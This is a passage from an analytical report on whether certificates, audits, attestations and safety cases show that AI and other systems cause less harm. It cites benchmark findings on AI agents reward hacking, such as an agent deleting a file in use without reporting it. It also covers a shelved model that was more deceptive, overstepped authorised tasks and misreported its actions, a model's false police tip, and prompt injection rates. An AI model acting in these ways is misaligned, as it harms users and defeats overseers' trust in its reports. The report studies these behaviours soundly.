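Zahan and Williams then estimated how likely each project was to score above the median, based on its age, size, downloads, contributors and number of dependencies. They paired high scorers with low scorers that had similar estimates. The high scorers had fewer open vulnerabilities.

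Part of this link may come from how the overall score is calculated. The score is a weighted average of 18 checks, one of which is whether the project has unfixed vulnerabilities. Unless Zahan and Williams removed that check, a project with many vulnerabilities would score lower for that reason alone.

The results for repair speed were mixed. Before matching, high-scoring projects were quicker to replace vulnerable dependencies after a fix came out, but after matching they were slower overall. Among larger, newer and more popular projects, the high-scoring ones were still quicker. Zahan and Williams suggest that the practices may be a burden for small, old projects with few contributors.

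This study provides no evidence about signatures. Scorecard checks whether a project signs its releases, but the check was inconclusive for 97.7% of the projects, so Zahan and Williams dropped it.

### Hospitals and factories

Outcomes are easier to measure in hospital accreditation, since a death is much harder to overlook than a software flaw. Outside inspectors check a hospital against standards, many of them about how staff treat patients. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen found a benefit, five did not, and none found overall harm.

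That is encouraging, but the evidence on mortality is narrower than the count suggests. The comparative studies that found lower mortality covered only two schemes, one American and one Danish. In some of these studies, patients did better at hospitals that followed the standards closely than at those that followed them poorly. Other studies found no such relationship.

*Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* describes a Danish study that adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals. Patients at hospitals with high compliance were less likely to die within 30 days, but just as likely to need urgent readmission. The paper reports similar results for heart attack patients in South Korea.

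Another Korean study, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, compared the same hospitals before and after their first accreditation in 2014. Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack or stroke fell significantly. This comparison rules out lasting differences between hospitals as an explanation, but not other changes over the same years, such as better drugs or faster ambulances.

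In the same study, hospitals that met the criteria for patient care, such as diagnosis, treatment and surgery, had lower mortality than hospitals that did not. This fits the idea that a control helps most when it is close to the harm. If the same is true of AI, a rule that tests the adviser's answers should protect customers better than a rule that checks whether a document exists.

Some accreditation research measures only processes, not outcomes. Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011), in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures*, compared accredited US hospitals with others on 16 publicly reported process measures of quality of care. Most of the researchers worked for the accreditor. A result of this kind can show that following one set of procedures is associated with following another, but not whether patients are more likely to recover.

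Factories and offices have used ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, for decades. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, comparing those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards.

Certification may have helped the certified companies survive, perhaps by winning customers who insist on it. But a company that is short of money is also unlikely to pay for a new quality system. The difference in survival also complicates later safety comparisons, because if the worst-run uncertified companies close, their accidents disappear from the data and the uncertified group looks safer than it was. A study of AI start-ups would have the same problem.

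### A 92% drop in insurance claims

Cyber Essentials is a voluntary British scheme for basic computer security, covering controls such as firewalls. According to the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with the certificate. A UK minister presented it in a speech as proof that the scheme works.

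CyberSmart (2024) cites an earlier figure, from an NCSC review, that has a clearer comparison group. The review found 80% fewer claims among certified organisations than among organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. CyberSmart also reports that 80% of organisations surveyed for the government's evaluation agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common attack. The claims data is better evidence, because the survey collected opinions from people who had mostly already chosen the scheme.

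These effects are very large, but few organisations take part. The Record reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, under 1%, held a certificate. Those that applied are probably unusual.

### Careful organisations choose certificates

Suppose a certificate has no effect. Each year, 2% of careful organisations and 10% of careless ones suffer an attack. Careful organisations make up 90% of those with the certificate and 10% of those without it. The attack rate is then 2.8% among certified organisations and 9.2% among the others, so the certificate appears to prevent about 70% of attacks.

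Researchers call this a selection effect. Matching reduces it only for the differences between organisations that researchers can measure. Zahan and Williams could match projects by age and size, but they had no measure of how much the programmers cared about security.

Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole Cyber Essentials figure. A 92% reduction means that certified organisations claim at 8% of the rate of uncertified ones. If the certificate had no effect, careless organisations would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones to produce that gap. This is possible, so the minister's word "proof" is too strong, but the scheme probably also does some good, since firewalls block some common attacks.

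### Better processes find more faults

Selection usually makes a certificate look better than it is, but differences in reporting can make it look worse. Suppose an uncertified company has 100 incidents in a year and notices 20 of them, while a certified company has 50 and notices 40. The certified company's records show twice as many incidents, although it had half as many.

This may be part of why reported vulnerabilities rose with the Scorecard score in 2022. A well-run project with a clear address for reports will receive more reports of its flaws. In Zahan and Williams' matched comparison, code review was associated with more known vulnerabilities, while the other four practices tested were associated with fewer. Reviewing code is unlikely to create vulnerabilities, but reviewed projects may attract more people who look for them.

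The problem is worse for AI because software does much of the searching. NIST used a tool to search transcripts of AI agents for cheating on tests, and warns that its figures reflect what the tool detected, which may differ from how the models behaved. AISI used a language model to find attempted cheating and treats its results as lower bounds for the same reason. Anthropic learned of the false tip to the Philadelphia police only because it went back through its transcripts, so a company that never searched would have had nothing to report.

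A regulator who ranked companies by the number of incidents they disclose would therefore penalize the ones that search hardest. A fair comparison requires the same outsider to look for incidents at every company in the same way.

### One name, several standards

Certificates also differ in how much they require, as SLSA's build levels do. Cyber Essentials has two levels, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* describes the basic one as a verified self-assessment.

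A study that treats all certificates as equal will hide these differences. If half the certified organisations follow a strict version that cuts incidents by 50% and half follow a lax one that does nothing, the average reduction is 25%. That figure understates the effect of the strict version and overstates the effect of the lax one. The Danish hospital study partly avoided this problem by comparing high and low compliance with the same standards.

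### Two Google models

For AI, independent measurements of how models behave now exist. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan also tests models privately for AI companies, but says that it pays for the public tests itself and has full control over the findings.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

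Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores each model by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scores below also draw on iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
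| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A scenario in which a model always cheats adds four percentage points to its score, so small differences in the table may come from only one or two scenarios. The gap between the two Google models is much larger. Gemini 3.8 Flash would have to go from always cheating to never cheating in about 14 of the 25 scenarios to close it.

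The bank could not have learned about this gap from a certificate that covered Google as a whole. It would have needed evidence about the particular model it planned to use.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, though, belongs to an earlier generation, and Google may have trained, tested and approved it differently from Neon, so the comparison does not show that one process produced two very different results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers training, safeguards, monitoring after launch and independent outside testing for a third model. With comparable signed records for Neon and Flash, a researcher could at least see which steps differed.

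The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Argon and 2.5% of the time against Carbon.

Even two tests of cheating can produce different rankings. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, 11% of the time, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Any OpenAI model in that comparison must therefore have cheated at least 39% of the time, although OpenAI took the top four places in Gray Swan's ranking. The two benchmarks give models different opportunities to cheat, and they may have tested different OpenAI models.

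A low cheating rate can still mean frequent cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 opportunities in a day would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once. The benchmark also doesn't measure harm.

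### The release that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own test results. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company announced the decision on 28 September. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and had planned to launch the improved model in October.

According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model was less inclined to give up on hard tasks but more deceptive than its predecessor. It also sometimes tried to use outside tools even when doing so was risky. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised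 tasks and for reporting its work to users.

This is good evidence that a gate can stop a release when the company has a commercial reason to go ahead. Stopping the release prevented any harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done to ChatGPT's users, but nobody knows how much harm that was, because the model never reached them.

Gates can also make released models safer on average without improving any model. Suppose a company trains ten models, eight that cheat 5% of the time and two that cheat 30% of the time. If it releases them all, the average cheating rate is 10%. If its gate stops both bad models, the average falls to 5%, and if it stops only one, to about 7.8%. The result depends on how well the tests identify the bad models and whether the company withholds models that fail.

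OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. The gate may have forced OpenAI to build a better-behaved model, and the timing fits. The two sets of tests also overlap somewhat, since Gray Swan counts crossing a forbidden boundary as cheating and GPT-6.1 Astra had trouble staying within its limits.

However, Gray Swan tests released models, so there is no score for the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra to compare with the 0.8%. Astra might have done well on the same benchmark and still failed OpenAI's tests for other reasons. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but doesn't name them.

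The improvement may also have begun earlier. OpenAI said the September model, GPT-6 Astra, was already significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Gray Swan's launch statement lists a "GPT6-Astra" among the models that cheated least, with rates between 0.7% and 9.5%. If this is the September model, OpenAI had a model with a fairly low cheating rate before it shelved anything.

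Several other things changed that autumn. After its models broke into outside systems, OpenAI paused the training of some capable models while it strengthened safeguards. Any of these changes could have improved GPT-6.2 Astra, even without the gate.

Chance also affects the results, because training runs vary. OpenAI shelved this model because it had done unusually badly, and the model after an unusually bad one will tend to be better even if the company changes nothing. With one shelved model and one successor, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the gate.

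### A study that could answer the question

A convincing study would need many organisations, a comparison group and an outsider to count the harm. Suppose 126 banks use AI advisers and all agree to adopt the same release gate. A lottery picks half of them to start in January, and the rest wait a year. Under this design, called staggered adoption, every bank eventually gets the gate, which makes recruitment easier, and the lottery prevents the most careful banks from all going first.

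An outside body then grades a random sample of 10,000 conversations from each bank, before January and again towards the end of the year. The graders don't know which banks have the gate. They will miss some mistakes, but at about the same rate in both groups, so a bank that searches hard for its own faults does not look worse. The results might look like this:

| Serious mistakes per 10,000 conversations | Before | After | Change |
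|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with the gate | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Banks still waiting | 20 | 17 | −3 |

The estimated effect of the gate is the difference between the two changes, a reduction of 5. A study of only the first group, using the same before-and-after design as the Korean study, would have reported a reduction of 8. The waiting group is especially important for AI because many companies buy from the same few suppliers. When a supplier releases a better model, mistakes fall at all the companies that use it. Without a waiting group, a bank that had just installed a gate would attribute that improvement to the gate.

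The number of banks depends on how much their results vary. If δ is the effect to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the banks' changes, an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level requires about

**15.7 × (σ/δ)²**

banks in each group. With an effect of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, that is 63 per group. Grading more conversations at each bank would help only a little if most of the variation comes from real changes at the banks.

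Serious mistakes are still only a proxy for harm, so the researchers should also collect data on complaints and missed repayments from a source outside the banks' control. They should fix the list of controls in advance and check that each bank runs them, or the results will mix banks with strict gates and banks with lax ones. Signed records would make that check easier. They should also count any bank that drops out or abandons its adviser, in case the worst ones leave.

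The same design would not work for the leading AI developers, because there are too few of them. With eight companies and the same variation, the study could reliably detect only a drop of about 20 mistakes, which here would mean eliminating them all. A large developer could instead randomise within the company, for example by assigning a new control to a random half of its internal AI agents and having outsiders grade the work of both halves.

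## What do laws and buyers accept as proof of good process?

Lawmakers and buyers have had to decide what evidence to accept without a trial like the one with 126 banks, and without knowing how well the evidence predicts harm. Most of their rules concern execution and result, meaning that the company carried out a step and that the step gave a certain finding. Under many of these rules, the company's own statement is sufficient evidence.

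### When the EU's duties start

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules. It treats a system as high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or screening job applicants. Safety components of certain products, such as medical devices, are also high-risk under Annex I. The bank's adviser may not be high-risk as long as it only answers questions, but an agent that decided who gets a loan probably would be.

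The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start of the high-risk duties at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Many papers still give the old date of 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Commission wanted the duties to start only after it had confirmed that the standards were available. Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates.

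Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A bank that launched a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could keep using it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor launching an identical system in January 2028 would have to meet them. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and to describe later changes, such as a rebuilt document index, as minor.

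### The provider as its own assessor

Three of the Act's duties are mainly about process. Risk management requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks, act on them, and test the system against measures and thresholds it set beforehand. Logging requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its life. Quality management requires the provider to have written procedures for design, testing, data and incident reports, and to specify who is responsible for what.

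For most Annex III systems, the provider decides for itself, without outside involvement, whether it has met these duties. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires the provider to verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and to examine its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies. The provider must also check that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system in use match the documentation.

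According to VDE, a German testing and certification organisation, biometric systems are the only Annex III category that can need an outside assessment, and their providers can avoid one by applying the relevant harmonised standards. When an outside assessment is necessary, the European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the outside body to examine the quality management system and the documentation, and to monitor the quality management system after approving it.

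According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a company that follows harmonised standards will have a presumption of conformity once the EU has published the standards in its Official Journal, meaning that authorities will treat the company as compliant unless they can show otherwise. If a standard requires only a documented procedure for choosing a threshold, the bank could document its choice of 0.90 and benefit from the presumption.

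Makers of many electronic goods already assess their own products under EU law, and the authorities rely on spot checks and fines. An inspector can buy a toaster and test it, but would depend heavily on the bank's records to check its credit-scoring system.

The Act also covers behaviour and outcomes, requiring providers to monitor high-risk systems in use and report serious incidents. The 2026 changes dropped the planned compulsory monitoring template, and the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. Regulators may find it hard to compare providers that monitor their systems in different ways.

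Another change could help companies that build on a supplier's closed system. If the bank turned such a system into a high-risk one, the supplier would have to provide documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the bank technical access for testing. This would fill some of the gaps left by a supplier's secrecy. But a supplier has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and many suppliers could simply add this prohibition to their terms.

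### Voluntary standards and American state laws

A company that wants a certificate before the EU duties start can seek one under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. A certification firm checks that the company has an AI policy, assesses risks, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects faults. The certificate covers the company's management system rather than any particular model, so it would not reveal a gap like the one Gray Swan found between two Google models.

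ETSI, a European standards body, covers continuous auditing, an idea close to governance-as-code, in its specification TS 104 008. A company turns each requirement into something measurable, and it or an outside assessor repeats the measurements throughout the system's life. This could catch a change that a yearly audit would miss for months. Following the specification does not on its own give a company the EU's presumption of conformity.

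American states have concentrated on the developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also forbids materially false statements about whether they follow the framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to GLACIS (2026). The Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

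*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

| Rule | Claims it mainly covers | Who vouches for them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Execution and result; behaviour and outcome through monitoring and incident reports | Usually the provider |
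| ISO/IEC 42001 | Execution | A certification firm that the company hires |
| ETSI TS 104 008 | Execution and result, repeatedly | The company or an outside assessor |
| California SB 53 | Execution and result; outcome through incident reports | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as New York's | The developer and, from 2028, an independent auditor |

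Incident reports are the closest thing to outcome evidence in the state laws, but the reporting deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the police, and a 72-hour deadline would not have shortened that delay.

### The form that suppliers signed

The US government has already tried self-assessment on a large scale for the software it buys. In September 2022, White House memorandum M-22-18 told federal agencies to collect a signed statement from software producers before using their products. On the standard form, a company executive attested that the company built its software in secure environments, kept provenance records as far as feasible and used automated tools to look for vulnerabilities. These are mostly execution claims, and the company did not have to attach evidence.

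Vought ended the requirement on 23 January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05, which called it "unproven and burdensome". He also objected that the form had distracted agencies from working out their own requirements and did not cover insecure hardware. The memo gives no figures for the burden or for any effect on security, so the evidence for repeal is about as weak as the evidence for the rule.

The old rule had a reasonable argument behind it. Every agency used the same form, so suppliers did not have to answer a different questionnaire for each one, and small agencies did not need experts to write their own. Knowingly making a false statement to the government can be a crime, so the executive who signed had a reason to check the claims first, which might do some good in a company where nobody had checked before. The form was much less useful for telling careful suppliers from careless ones,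 because both could sign it.

The form is now optional, and agencies may also demand a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. The memo tells agencies that demand one for a cloud platform to require that it describe the environment actually running. The list is a claim about origin, and a buyer with access to the service can check parts of it more easily than a promise to follow secure practices.

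### Machine checks every three days

FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, has moved towards evidence collected by software. Under its older process, a provider's security plan often ran to 800 pages or more, and assessors reviewed it once a year. A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, began as a pilot in 2025, and FedRAMP announced in June 2026 that it was widely available (*Propelling Change*, 2026). The new rules run until the end of 2028, although some will not become mandatory until late 2027 (FedRAMP notice, 2026).

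Under the pilot's rules, set out in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, the provider wrote software that tested the live service against a set of Key Security Indicators. A test might query every storage system to see whether encryption was on. The provider had to repeat these tests at least every seven days, or every three at the stricter level, and every three months it had to check the procedures that people carry out. Failed tests and breakdowns in the testing itself both counted as vulnerabilities that the provider had to deal with.

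Outside assessors then examined the tests. They had to check whether the software covered every part of the service and whether staff followed the written procedures. They could not rely on screenshots, except to judge the process that produced them. The provider had to pass on the assessors' results unchanged.

FedRAMP also barred the assessor from recommending for or against certification and kept that decision for itself. This is a clever rule, because an overall pass is the most valuable favour a friendly auditor can do for a client. A less strict rule let assessors advise the companies they were assessing, as long as this did not compromise their objectivity. FedRAMP's preview of its 2026 rules keeps the emphasis on verifying processes and outcomes as well as documents.

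In its review of the pilot's second phase, FedRAMP praised letting providers demonstrate security in their own way, which it said freed them from "checkbox compliance". The drawback for a buyer is that two certified services may have defined failure differently. FedRAMP also found that reviews went faster when the provider had clearly defined failure, which suggests that some had not.

FedRAMP 20x provides recent evidence for result claims, which is a clear improvement on an old document. It is too new to show whether certified services have fewer break-ins. It also covers only the security of the cloud service, so the bank's adviser could pass every test and still recommend a ruinous loan.

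### The allegations against Delve

Recent evidence doesn't help if it is fabricated. Delve, a compliance start-up, sells help with two common security credentials. A SOC 2 report is an accountancy firm's opinion on how well a company protects its customers' data, and ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports an accuser's allegations that Delve fabricated evidence for both and sent customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper testing.

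The dispute began with *Delve*, an anonymous post by DeepDelver. It describes a group of customers who became suspicious because they had to do so little to become compliant, mostly adopting and signing templates. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* describes an allegation that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error.

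Delve denies the accusations and, according to Hindustan Times, responded that every compliance platform uses policy templates. Its chief executive admitted that the company "grew too fast", apologised to customers, and offered them free repeat audits and a new network of auditors. Y Combinator, which had backed the company, parted ways with it. WeMoral also reports that a class action followed, but there appears to have been no ruling or settlement, and the allegations remain unproven.

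The defence about templates is partly convincing. Reports on the same standard share a lot of wording, so similar policies would prove little. Identical test results would be much harder to explain. For example, if auditors checked whether companies closed departing employees' accounts on time, and one company in ten had closed an account late, about 49 of 494 honest reports would record this.

Whatever happened at Delve, software companies and their auditors have little incentive to make audits strict. A company usually wants a SOC 2 report because customers won't sign a contract without one. A strict audit takes longer, costs more and might lose the sale. The company pays the auditor, who hopes to be hired again next year. The customer that hands over its data has the most interest in a strict audit, but it neither chooses nor pays the auditor. Others may rely on the report too. Corporate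 Compliance Insights writes that at least one listed company reportedly advertised its SOC 2 status in securities filings based on a Delve report.

### Missing audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers that use such software must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

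The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The ratio is a result claim, but this law sets no pass mark for it. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. The others had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. If an employer has posted nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

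The city's own checks were weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit. The Comptroller reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

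An employer with a bad ratio has good reasons not to publish it. A published ratio of 0.75 might help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day counts as a separate violation, so the fines can add up, but only if the city finds out.

### Making false evidence a bad bargain

In purely financial terms, faking or hiding evidence pays when

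**saving > chance of discovery × penalty**

Suppose the bank could save €200,000 by inventing a year of test results. If the chance of discovery were one in two, a penalty above €400,000 would make the expected loss greater than the saving. If the chance were one in 17, roughly New York City's detection rate, the penalty would have to exceed €3.4 million.

Some penalties for false statements are large. Under the US False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its loss from a contractor that knowingly made a false claim for payment. McGuireWoods reports that Honeywell Aerospace agreed in September 2026 to pay $2 million to settle a case about cybersecurity on defence contracts. The act also gives whistleblowers a share of the money, which makes discovery more likely because employees are often the only people who know that a record is false. But the act helps only when public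 money is at stake, so it would not protect the bank's customers.

In the EU, a large company that breaches the duties for high-risk AI systems can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving the authorities false information is only 1% or €7.5 million, again whichever is higher. If a company risked both fines at their maximum percentages, lying would raise the total from 3% to 4% of turnover. Lying would therefore lower its expected fine if it cut the chance of discovery by more than a quarter.

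Requiring independent signers makes it harder for someone inside a company to fake a pass. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's full gate rejected a robustness result signed by the model's own team, so an engineer could not fake a pass alone. This gives much less protection when the whole company wants the pass, because both signers have the same employer.

Evidence drawn directly from a company's systems is much harder to fake than a filled-in template, because the company would have to invent thousands of dated readings that agree with each other and with a live service that the assessor can query. But the company still controls those systems and can leave a server off the list or run the tests on a better-configured copy, so FedRAMP's assessors have to check coverage. The method also works only for facts that software can read.

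Auditors also need to be checked. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that AICPA, the American accountants' institute, has issued guidance for the peer reviewers who inspect audit firms. CertPro adds that reviewers should examine several SOC 2 engagements at firms that do many of them, and look at how the firm uses templates. This takes little effort and would quickly expose reports that share a typing error. It may not work for long, because a language model can easily reword each copy of a report.

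The institute is also backing a certificate for AI systems and agents, developed with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The certificate is in a pilot phase, and a full launch is expected in early 2027, according to Journal of Accountancy. A certificate like this would be more credible if an insurer relied on it and had to pay when a certified agent caused harm, because lax audits would then cost the insurer money.

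The best evidence for any of these remedies comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors typically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half of the factories in the experiment, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

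The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factories. Repeating a pollution reading is also easier than repeating a judgement about risk management. Still, the study had a comparison group and measured the effect on an outcome, which no study of AI audits has done. A state could copy the design by requiring frontier developers to pay into a fund, assigning their auditors by lot and paying a second firm to repeat a sample of the tests. The pool of qualified firms would be small, and some may already sell other services to the same developers, so the state would have to exclude those firms from the draw.

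## How much should process evidence add to a safety case?

An honest auditor can confirm that the bank ran its tests and recorded the scores correctly. Somebody still has to decide whether those scores, along with everything else the bank knows, make the adviser safe enough to release. Engineers in dangerous industries write this reasoning down as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). AI companies have only begun to write them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star", and in November its *Managing frontier AI risk* listed them among the processes the company had introduced.

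### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the adviser rarely gives harmful advice". Evidence is something somebody observed, such as a test score. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, or why several smaller claims together support a larger one.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives an example in which the claim that a test process is sound rests on three smaller claims: the testers can reliably judge each result, their procedure is sound, and the software they tested is the actual software. The argument also needs a claim that nothing else could make the testing unsound, because otherwise the test could mislead even if all three were true. An attestation supports the claim about which software the testers used, but it is not evidence that software which passes the test is safe.

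The bank's main claim might be that the adviser is safe enough to answer customers' questions about loans and savings, giving at most one seriously harmful answer in 10,000. A short safety case could support this claim with six smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | What an attestation adds | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank tested the version it is releasing | Provenance and test records with matching hashes | Most of the support | Parts of the system that no hash covers |
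| The adviser passed the test | Scores on a fixed set of questions | Assurance that the scores are genuine | Whether the graders recognised bad advice |
| The test questions resemble customers' questions | A comparison with a sample of real ones | Assurance that somebody made the comparison | What customers will ask next month |
| Requests for large loans go to a person | Gate rules and logs | Assurance of which rules were in force | Whether that person reads the request |
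| The bank would notice harm and withdraw the adviser | Complaints data and a withdrawal drill | Assurance that the drill took place | Whether staff would act as fast in a real case |
| Nothing else could cause serious harm | A study of possible hazards | Assurance of who signed the study | Hazards that nobody thought of |

Safety engineers call a doubt about a safety case a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as complaints from customers whom the adviser talked into loans they could not afford. An undermining defeater challenges the evidence itself, for instance by suggesting that an engineer edited the scores. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim, perhaps because the test included nobody in a debt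 crisis. Attestations mostly address undermining defeaters.

Barrett and colleagues give the example of a company that claims it could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Part of its evidence is a successful test of the emergency protocol. The defeater is that staff may not follow the protocol under pressure, and signing the test record would not weaken that objection.

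Small doubts also add up. Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each part of a seven-part fragment of a safety case to reach 95% confidence overall. If the bank were 95% sure of each of its six claims, and the doubts were independent, it could be only about 74% sure that all six were true. An attestation that removed every doubt about the first claim would raise this to 77%.

### What an attested pass is worth

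To see how much a single attestation adds, suppose a buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that a system like the adviser is safe. Safe systems pass a certain test 95% of the time, and unsafe ones 60%. The buyer sees only a report of the result, and 30% of reports are marked "pass" whatever happened, because somebody faked the result, tested the wrong version or never ran the test.

Out of 1,000 such systems, 800 are safe and 200 are unsafe. The buyer would receive a "pass" for 772 of the safe ones and 144 of the unsafe ones, so a pass raises the buyer's probability that a system is safe from 0.80 to 0.84 (772/916). If an attestation rules out the unreliable reports, 760 safe systems and 120 unsafe ones pass, and a pass raises the probability to 0.86 instead.

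The same attestation does much more for a better test, one that only 10% of unsafe systems pass.

| Test | Belief after a reported pass | Belief after an attested pass |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of unsafe systems pass | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 10% of unsafe systems pass | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The attestation removes about 13% of the buyer's remaining doubt with the weak test and about 70% with the strong one. An attestation removes doubt about the report, so it helps most when the test distinguishes well between safe and unsafe systems. If the bank can make only one improvement, it should improve the test, which raises the buyer's confidence from 0.84 to 0.91 without any attestation.

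The general rule is Bayes' theorem, written in odds:

**odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if safe) / P(evidence if unsafe)**

The buyer starts with odds of 4 to 1. An attested pass on the weak test multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and a pass on the strong test multiplies them by 9.5. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend weighing evidence this way, by asking how likely it would be if the claim were false. In one of their examples, a company has checked its method for judging test results against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have since changed, the check is no evidence that the method suits the new version, because it would have turned out the same either way.

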